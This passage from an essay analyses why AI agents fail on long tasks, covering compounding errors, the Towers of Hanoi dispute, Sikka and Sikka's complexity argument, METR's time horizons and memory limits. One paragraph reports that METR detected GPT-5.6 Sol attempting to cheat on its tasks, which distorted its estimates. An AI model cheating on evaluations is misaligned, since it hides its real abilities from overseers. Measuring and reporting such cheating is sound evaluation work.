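Checking makes a bigger difference. Suppose a test after each step catches nine out of ten errors, never rejects a correct step, and makes the model try again. At *p* = 0.999, half of all runs then get through about 6,900 steps without an uncaught error. With a perfect test after every 100 steps, the model can finish a task of any length by retrying each block that fails. It completes a block correctly 90% of the time, so each block takes 1.1 attempts on average. If the only test comes after 10,000 steps, the model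 needs about 22,000 attempts on average. All this assumes that a second attempt doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

### Keeping a running total

To measure execution separately from planning and knowledge, Sinha and colleagues put a dictionary in the prompt that gave five-letter words values between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models had to answer without intermediate tokens.

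All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was right in fewer than half of its runs. The total after 15 turns lies between −1,485 and 1,485, so it fits in 12 bits.

Accuracy fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate doesn't explain this result. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, so an old mistake didn't count again. The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these two causes, they edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong.

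When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion weights stayed almost perfect. Accuracy fell, even in the largest models, when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to produce likely continuations tends to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Since the edited histories had the same format and number of turns, a shortage of memory can't explain why accuracy was lower when they contained more errors.

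Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the prompt helped the other models.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning tokens, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps. The result may overstate how many consecutive steps GPT-5 can take, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

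### Long contexts and long runs

Accuracy also falls when a prompt gets longer but the task stays the same. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) summarises earlier tests in which many models' scores at about 32,000 tokens were less than half their scores on short texts. Olmo 3's falling scores on RULER are a more recent example. Most of the text in such tests is padding, which the model doesn't need to retain, so these losses don't come from a lack of states. More likely causes are attention that spreads over too many tokens and a lack of long texts in training.

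*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that AI agents become less accurate within a single long run, with average accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. The paper interprets the decline as a rising error rate, but a constant rate of new errors would produce a similar decline if the scoring also counts errors caused only by earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' scoring avoids this problem.

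Studies commonly find that agents fail to recover from mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", meaning that most current designs have little ability to detect and undo an early mistake. The formula's assumption that mistakes are not corrected is fairly accurate for such agents.

Newer models still have this trouble with long runs. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes, some of which need a chain of mechanical events. On one of its tasks, the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and of GPT-6 Astra on its own fell to about a fifth of their starting level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran inside Codex CLI, so the same model can decline at different rates in different programs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as unsettled whether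 reliability on long tasks improves with scale and how much of it is due to the model rather than the program around it.

### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

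In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without using tools. They gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and checked the moves with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below the limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

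*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blames the experiment's design. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models also cut their lists short and wrote that they were doing so to save space. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, and they point out that the first wrong move usually comes around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. The output limit therefore matters for the largest puzzles but doesn't explain the collapse.

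Compounding errors explain part of the failure on larger puzzles. If the error rate per move is constant and half the runs have failed by move 40, only about 1% will get through 255 moves. But at that rate, 42% of runs would also fail with five disks, which take 31 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five. The same model went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, so the error rate per move must depend on the size of the puzzle.

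Shojaee and colleagues reject random sampling as the cause, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse without it. At eight disks, the model solved 18% with sampling and none when it always took the most probable token. This is good evidence that unlucky draws aren't the main cause, but errors could still compound without sampling, since the most probable token can also be wrong.

Lawsen had a stronger objection to another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river by boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller versions, and note that the models mostly failed with just three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

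Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they set out to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself, and using code avoids that. Both are right about their own tests, because the models had learned the procedure and could write it down but couldn't follow it for 255 moves in one response.

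None of these failures came from a lack of states. Ten disks can be in 3^10 = 59,049 arrangements, so a position fits in 16 bits.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and had it make one move per call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement, and a program passed both to the next call.

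For each move, the program collected answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The chance of finishing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. For *p* = 0.999, it depends on *k* as follows:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect run |
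|---|---|
| 1 vote | about 10^−456 |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. Raising the lead to four would allow a run about a thousand times as long, so the votes needed per move grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

This works because the program takes a separate vote on each move. Two attempts at a thousand consecutive moves would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed to vote on such blocks grows exponentially with their length. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal improvements from majority voting on their running totals. In the runs with many turns, the answers being compared were presumably all generated from the same history, including its mistakes.

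Voting also fails if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced these repeated errors by discarding any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Cui and colleagues classify a program that carries only a short summary from one call to the next as the weakest kind. The summary here was the arrangement of 20 disks, which fits in 32 bits, and the previous move. A system with so little memory between calls made a million correct moves, so the earlier failures with eight disks must have come from errors in execution. But the experiment is less informative about tasks that nobody has divided into small steps, because the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson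 and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be divided this way.

### Agents that carry their own results forward

Pai and Xian had the model itself carry information forward while computing MD5, which turns a message into a 128-bit code by scrambling four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had to call simple tools 196 times in a row and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. The tools did the arithmetic, so a wrong result meant the model had made a bookkeeping mistake.

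With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs looped, stopped early or were aborted by the researchers during development. The success rate is 62% without those 71 runs and 20% with them. By the formula, these rates correspond to per-call accuracies of 99.8% and 99.2%.

The errors weren't independent. Seven runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. Success also fell sharply when the program didn't send the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each call. When Pai and Xian moved the same text from the reasoning channel to the visible reply, the model still failed, usually within the first 24 calls. The information was in the context window in both cases, but the model used it properly only when it was in the reasoning channel.

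In Qiao and colleagues' experiment with arithmetic expressions, a program kept the record instead. The test had 1,300 expressions, 100 for each of 13 lengths from 1 to 30 operators. At each step, the model chose an operator in one call and calculated the result in a second. For example, 15/5 + 19/3 became 3 + 19/3, and the agent reached 28/3 after six calls. At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than a single response by 18 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 23 with Llama3.1-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air.

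On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than a single response, or did worse. It makes two calls per operator, and any of them can go wrong. An expression with 30 operators takes 60 calls, so even at 99% accuracy per call, only 55% of answers would be right. With GLM4.5-air, the agent raised overall accuracy from 73% to 83%, but failures from wrong formats or unfinished answers rose from 11 to 90. Of the agent's 126 mathematical failures, 60 came from doing operations in the wrong order and 66 from wrong calculations. A wrong number stays in the record, so all later steps use it.

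### How much memory the tasks needed

This is the least that a system has to carry from step to step in these experiments:

| Task | Memory needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, 15 turns | 12 bits | Qwen3-32B right in fewer than half of runs |
| Running total, 2,176 words | 19 bits | GPT-5 right in at least 80% |
| Hanoi, 8 disks, one response | 13 bits | most reasoning models near zero |
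| Hanoi, 20 disks, one call per move | 32 bits, plus the last move | perfect with voting |
| MD5, 196 calls | 128 bits, plus the message, starting values and round number | 21 of 34 finished runs right |
| Expression with 30 operators | about 130 bytes | agent better by 18 to 35 points |

A window of a million tokens holds about 2 megabytes, thousands of times more than any of these tasks requires. A model that fails at 30 operators can't have run out of 10^5,000,000 states, so errors limit performance on these tasks before the number of states does.

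None of the experiments comes close to the finite-state limit, so they don't test it. Researchers could reach it by shrinking the window. Suppose a program lets the model keep only 1,000 tokens of notes, about 2 kilobytes, while it reads a list of random ID numbers that it must later recognise. If the model fails because the notes are too small, longer notes will help, but better accuracy per step and repeated voting won't. If it fails because errors compound, then usually accuracy and voting will help and longer notes won't.

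A failure also doesn't show that the architecture is incapable of a task. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives the example of counting letters in a word. This is possible in principle, because a model could store how many times each letter occurs in each token and add up the numbers. People often blame tokenisation for mistakes because tokens hide the individual letters. To find the source of an error, Boman recommends changing one stage at a time, such as the tokens, the decoding rule or the intermediate text, and measuring how the error rate changes. Sinha and colleagues did this when they edited the history.

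### From short training texts to long ones

A model may fail on long inputs because it learned a rule that works only on short ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion weights to add numbers. Models trained on 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit numbers, though training on 30 digits did carry over to 60. Beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference.

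Yang and colleagues ask how long the training strings must be to identify a rule. They assume an ideal learner that receives the right answer for every string up to some length and knows roughly how complicated the rule is. Even this learner can need very long strings. For example, the rules "reject everything" and "accept strings with at least a million a's" give the same answer for every string shorter than a million symbols, although writing the number in the second rule takes only 20 bits.

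Yang and colleagues prove that, for fixed-precision transformers, the necessary length can grow exponentially with the size of the rule's description, but no faster. If precision inside attention grows with the length of the input, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length, even for two-layer transformers.

The proof of the second result uses equations in whole numbers, such as *x* · *y* = *z*. For any system of such equations, it constructs a rule that accepts a string only if the numbers of *x*'s, *y*'s and *z*'s in it are a solution. If there is no solution, the rule rejects every string. If one could calculate how long a string must be to tell this rule from one that rejects everything, one could try all strings up to that length and find out whether the equations have a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

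Deployed models have fixed precision, so the more favourable result is the relevant one. Having only finitely many values makes the rules easier to identify from examples.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, start from Li and Cotterell's result that fixed-precision transformers without position vectors correspond to finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left. They compare two such transformers by building a third machine of this kind, which moves to a special state as soon as the two disagree. This machine can change state at most some number *C* of times, so if the transformers agree on every string of up to *C* symbols, they agree on all strings.

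In principle, a complete test up to length *C* would show whether a model has learned a general rule or only special cases. For a model of commercial size, however, Henry and colleagues' formulas for *C* give lengths far beyond any real text.

Their comparison of using longer training strings with using more of them is more useful. Suppose a rule depends on 15 changes of state in a row, and at each stage only one of two equally likely letters causes the next change. A random string of 15 letters has a 1 in 32,768 chance of getting through all 15 changes, and a random string of 30 letters has a 57% chance. Doubling the length therefore makes these informative strings almost 19,000 times as common, while doubling the number of strings gives only twice as many of them. Extra length helps less once most strings already get through all the changes. Henry and colleagues' experiments, which included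 tests on strings five times as long as those in training, supported the theory.

The learner is also idealised. It draws weights at random until a set fits every training example, whereas real training adjusts the weights gradually and may produce a rule that works only for short strings.

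## What the limits imply for forecasts of long-running agents

Most of the failures in the last section were mistakes in execution, which better models can reduce. A mathematical limit on how much work an agent can do would be harder to overcome. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues for such a limit, claiming that language models and the agents built from them can neither correctly carry out tasks above a certain complexity nor check one another's work on them. Wired publicised the argument in January 2026.

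### A limit on computing time

Unlike the finite-state view, which concerns memory, Sikka and Sikka's argument concerns computation time. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so for *N* tokens with vectors of *d* numbers each, the number of operations grows in proportion to *N*²*d*. For prompts of the same length, a model does the same amount of work whether the question is easy or hard. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for any 17-token prompt, including one that asked for an explanation of renewable energy and one that posed a puzzle about squaring a number.

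Comparing tokens accounts for very few of those operations. The model has about 3.2 billion weights and uses each one for a multiplication and an addition per token, so 17 tokens take 3.2 billion × 17 × 2 ≈ 109 billion operations. This part of the work grows only in proportion to *N*, so *N*²*d* describes the total only for very long prompts. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the work in one pass have some limit.

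Sikka and Sikka then use the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It implies, for example, that a computer can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps that it cannot solve in about *n*². Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size *n* whose complexity is *n*³ or higher, a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination too.

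### More passes and faster methods

A single pass has limited power, and the TC0 bound is even stricter than theirs because it also limits the number of consecutive steps. But an agent writes many tokens, and each one takes another pass. If the prompt has *N* tokens and the agent writes *T* more, the total computation for attention grows in proportion to (*N* + *T*)²*d*. The theorem doesn't limit *T*, so an agent can get more computing time by writing more tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that polynomially many tokens are enough for every problem in P, including those that take *n*³ steps, provided that the window and precision can grow.

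One of Sikka and Sikka's example tasks is to list every string of *k* tokens from a given set. With two tokens and *k* = 10, there are 1,024 strings, which take about 10,000 tokens to write, well within the output limit of a current model. With *k* = 40, the list has about 44 trillion tokens, so no agent will ever finish it, but an ordinary computer would also need a very large disk to store it. The number of strings is 2^*k*, and 2^40 takes only 40 doublings to compute, so Sikka and Sikka are wrong to add that a model cannot even work out how many strings exist.

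Their example of matrix multiplication treats the number of steps one method takes as the number the task requires. The school method uses *n*³ multiplications to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses about *n*^2.81, and others have since improved on it. Nobody has proved that the task needs much more than *n*² steps.

Even the school method of multiplying matrices fits within their limit. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 20,000 tokens, and *N*² is at least 400 million. The school method needs only a million multiplications. A single pass may well get the product wrong, but not for lack of total computing time.

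The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that for any time limit, some problems need more time. This applies to laptops too, and people don't conclude that laptops are unreliable at all complicated tasks.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that it helps reasoning models to write many tokens before they answer. They give two reasons, which they call intuitions to examine more rigorously in later work. One is that each pass still has the same limit, and a single step of the task may exceed it. But every algorithm for a conventional computer consists of tiny steps, and the chain-of-thought constructions use steps simple enough for a single layer to carry out.

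Their other reason is that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. This is true of some tasks at some budgets. The Towers of Hanoi with 60 disks takes more than 10^18 moves, which would take over 36 years at a billion moves per second. But in the Apple experiments with the puzzle that they cite as evidence, the models failed at eight disks with most of their token budget unused. Meyerson and colleagues later solved the puzzle with 20 disks by making a new model call for every move.

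They also write that their work is about individual models and that several working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, which is stated for agents as well as models. An agent that calls a model a thousand times and stores the results is a combined system, even if every call goes to the same model.

### Checking another agent's work

Sikka and Sikka argue that one agent cannot verify another's work on a hard task because checking is often harder than doing. Their main example is a claim that a particular route is the shortest through 20 cities. Comparing it with every alternative would mean checking about 10^17 routes.

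A faster exact method has existed since 1962. It works out the shortest way to visit each subset of the cities, stores the result, and uses it for larger subsets. For 20 cities this takes around 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so Sikka and Sikka are right that some claims of this kind are impractical to check, but they are wrong that checking in general takes as long as solving.

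Matrix multiplication is a counterexample from their paper. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, an agent can pick a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two sides differ with a probability of at least one half. Each comparison takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 1,000, twenty comparisons take 60 million multiplications and have a less than one in a million chance of missing an error, while multiplying the matrices by the school method takes a billion. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test in the 1970s.

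Finding an answer and checking it are even more separate with proof checkers. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of its logic. A model may need millions of tokens and many failed attempts to find a proof, but Lean only has to check the finished one. The checking agent doesn't even need to contain a language model. Wired's article described a start-up, Harmonic, whose models write their answers in Lean for this reason.

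Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement means what the user wanted. Most work that people give to agents has no formal statement, so an agent that checks a market analysis or a software design has to rely on judgement. The difficulty this creates for long runs comes from the lack of a precise standard, not from computational complexity.

### METR's time horizons

Forecasters mostly work from measurements instead of theorems. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task six times. From the results METR fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that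 takes people a time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve equals 0.5, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve equals 0.8.

A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that it can run for two hours. It usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person does. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such a task depends on memory, but a list of earlier attempts may be only a few pages long.

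*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with reasoning and tool use. If forgetting had been the main obstacle in those years, longer memory would presumably have ranked higher among the causes.

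METR corrected its estimates on 3 March 2026 after finding a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, the correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The same file gives a doubling time of 129 days for models released after 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

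By then the tasks were becoming too easy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, calls the set nearly saturated. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 take people that long. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of about 17.4 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

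Cheating made the estimates even less certain. In June, METR (2026) detected more attempts to cheat by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. Metavert reports estimates of about 11 hours if METR counts the runs with cheating as failures, 71 if it leaves them out, and more than 270 if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and includes tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold per year, compared with about 3.3-fold for a doubling time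 of seven months.

Forecasts based on a slowdown have done badly so far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. In early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would fall below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. If the estimated doubling time of 3.6 months is right, growth hasn't fallen below that rate yet.

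The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that the human times are exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

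### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in his 2025 essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

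*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. These ratios can be used to estimate horizons at high reliability, which METR doesn't measure because that would take many more very short tasks.

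Metavert lists both horizons for six models, so it's possible to test the ratio:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon | METR's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
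| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes | 0.18 |

All six ratios are below 0.32. For four of the models, Ord's figure lies within METR's confidence interval, and METR reads both horizons off a curve whose shape it chose in advance, so no single row is enough to refute him. But all six ratios differ from his prediction in the same direction. Success falls off earlier than a constant failure rate would suggest and then declines more slowly.

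A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 25 hours on the other half. Each group fits Ord's model exactly, but across all tasks the 50% horizon is about 3.5 hours and the 80% horizon is about 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.20.

METR's results for individual tasks support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results. Success therefore depended much more on the kind of task than on luck during the run.

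In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found another departure from the model. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Under the model, a system with a half-life of one hour should drop from 98% success to 71% over that range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty did rise with length, so going from a horizon of 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger improvement than going from three minutes to 30.

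Ord's model is still a useful warning that a 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of task someone can hand over without checking the work. Its estimates for high reliability are probably too optimistic. It gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives less than one minute.

Both curves allow *h* to grow indefinitely as models improve, and METR reports no sign that growth is slowing. If agents were reaching a memory limit, success should drop steeply on tasks that require more than a certain amount of information.

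### Shorter horizons in everyday work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compared an extrapolation of METR's 80% horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for agents doing OpenAI's own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for those doing Google's (about nine minutes).

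The gap partly reflects a difference in tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result. The 26.7 hours is also an estimate, which Naam made by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks, into METR's units.

Tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length can also sharply reduce an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers give an agent are impossible or badly specified, and the rest follow Ord's model. The 80% horizon is then only 0.09 of the half-life instead of 0.32. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to his argument. Without knowing how common they are, it's hard to tell how much of the factor of 133 comes from agents' weaknesses.

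OpenAI's internal figures look better at 50% success than at 80%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, although they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. The agents therefore seem to succeed half the time on tasks of very roughly two hours, about ten times the length Naam gives for 80% success at OpenAI. Opus 4.6 has a similarly wide gap between its 50% and 80% task lengths on METR's tasks.

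Other tests from November suggest that judgement is a bigger obstacle than length. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A bigger context window wouldn't obviously help with any of these tasks.

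### Two weeks on a compiler

Agents can work on one project for far longer than a single window allows. For example, in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents took in two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The result had 100,000 lines of code and could compile Linux.

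Sessions averaged about 70,000 tokens of output, which fits easily into one window. The project's memory was a shared store of files, so no agent had to hold the whole history in its window. An agent that wanted to work on a problem wrote a small file to claim it, so that the others would choose something else, and agents left notes on their progress for later sessions.

Carlini also gave the agents an easy way to check their work. When their compiler failed on Linux, they compiled most of the system with GCC, an established compiler, and only some files with their own. If the result worked, the files their compiler mishandled had to be among those GCC had compiled. Sikka and Sikka's argument leaves out this kind of checking, in which finding the faulty file is much easier than writing a compiler.

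The run also reached a limit that theory does not predict, while the store of files still had plenty of room. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke parts that already worked, and Carlini judged that the project was close to the limits of the model's ability.

Companies have since reported longer tasks but given fewer details. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 directing hundreds of copies of itself for days, which is similar to Carlini's project on a larger scale. Neither description includes how often such runs fail.

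### Memory and learning on the job

Some forecasters consider memory the main obstacle to agents that can do a whole job. The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that language models don't improve with practice the way a human employee does. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the notes were. Patel had also seen Claude Code undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary of their conversation left out the reason for the change.

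He raised the problem again in a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, using the example of a video editor who spends months learning what an audience likes. Researchers call this ability continual learning, and the term usually means that the model's weights keep changing while it works.

Amodei replied that developers may not need continual learning. A model learns a lot in training and more from the text in its window, and a million tokens is as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He thought these two kinds of learning could be enough for most of what Anthropic wants to achieve, and he regarded longer windows as an engineering problem. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

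Other forecasts depend on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They expect AI to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. These dates would be wrong if research needs a kind of learning that files and long context windows can't provide, but theorems about finite-state machines don't settle whether it does.

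Theory sets a minimum for memory. If two histories of a project require different actions later, the agent's memory has to differ between them, or it will treat both the same way. For example, once the summary left out Patel's explanation, nothing in the window distinguished a deliberate choice from an accident. Suppose a job produces 1,000 new facts a day, each takes 50 tokens to record, and any of them may matter later. A million-token window is full after 20 days. We can confidently forecast that the agent will then need files, a longer window or some other extra storage, even if its reasoning improves.

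Continual learning would not remove this requirement. A model with 500 billion four-bit weights can store at most 250 gigabytes in them, however long it trains. Files can keep growing, so they are the better solution for capacity. The argument for changing the weights is that practice may produce skills that nobody can write down, as in Patel's saxophone example. We can't evaluate that argument by counting states, because it depends on how models learn.

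The minimum also doesn't imply a maximum length for tasks. The 20-disk puzzle took a million moves with almost no memory, while the record of a billion ID numbers needs far more memory but only minutes of running time. A forecast that agents will never get beyond a day, a month or a year of human work needs another argument, such as one about error rates, judgement or cost. METR's chart can't show how much memory matters, because it ranks tasks only by how long people take. To find out, researchers would have to compare tasks of the same length that require agents to remember very different amounts.
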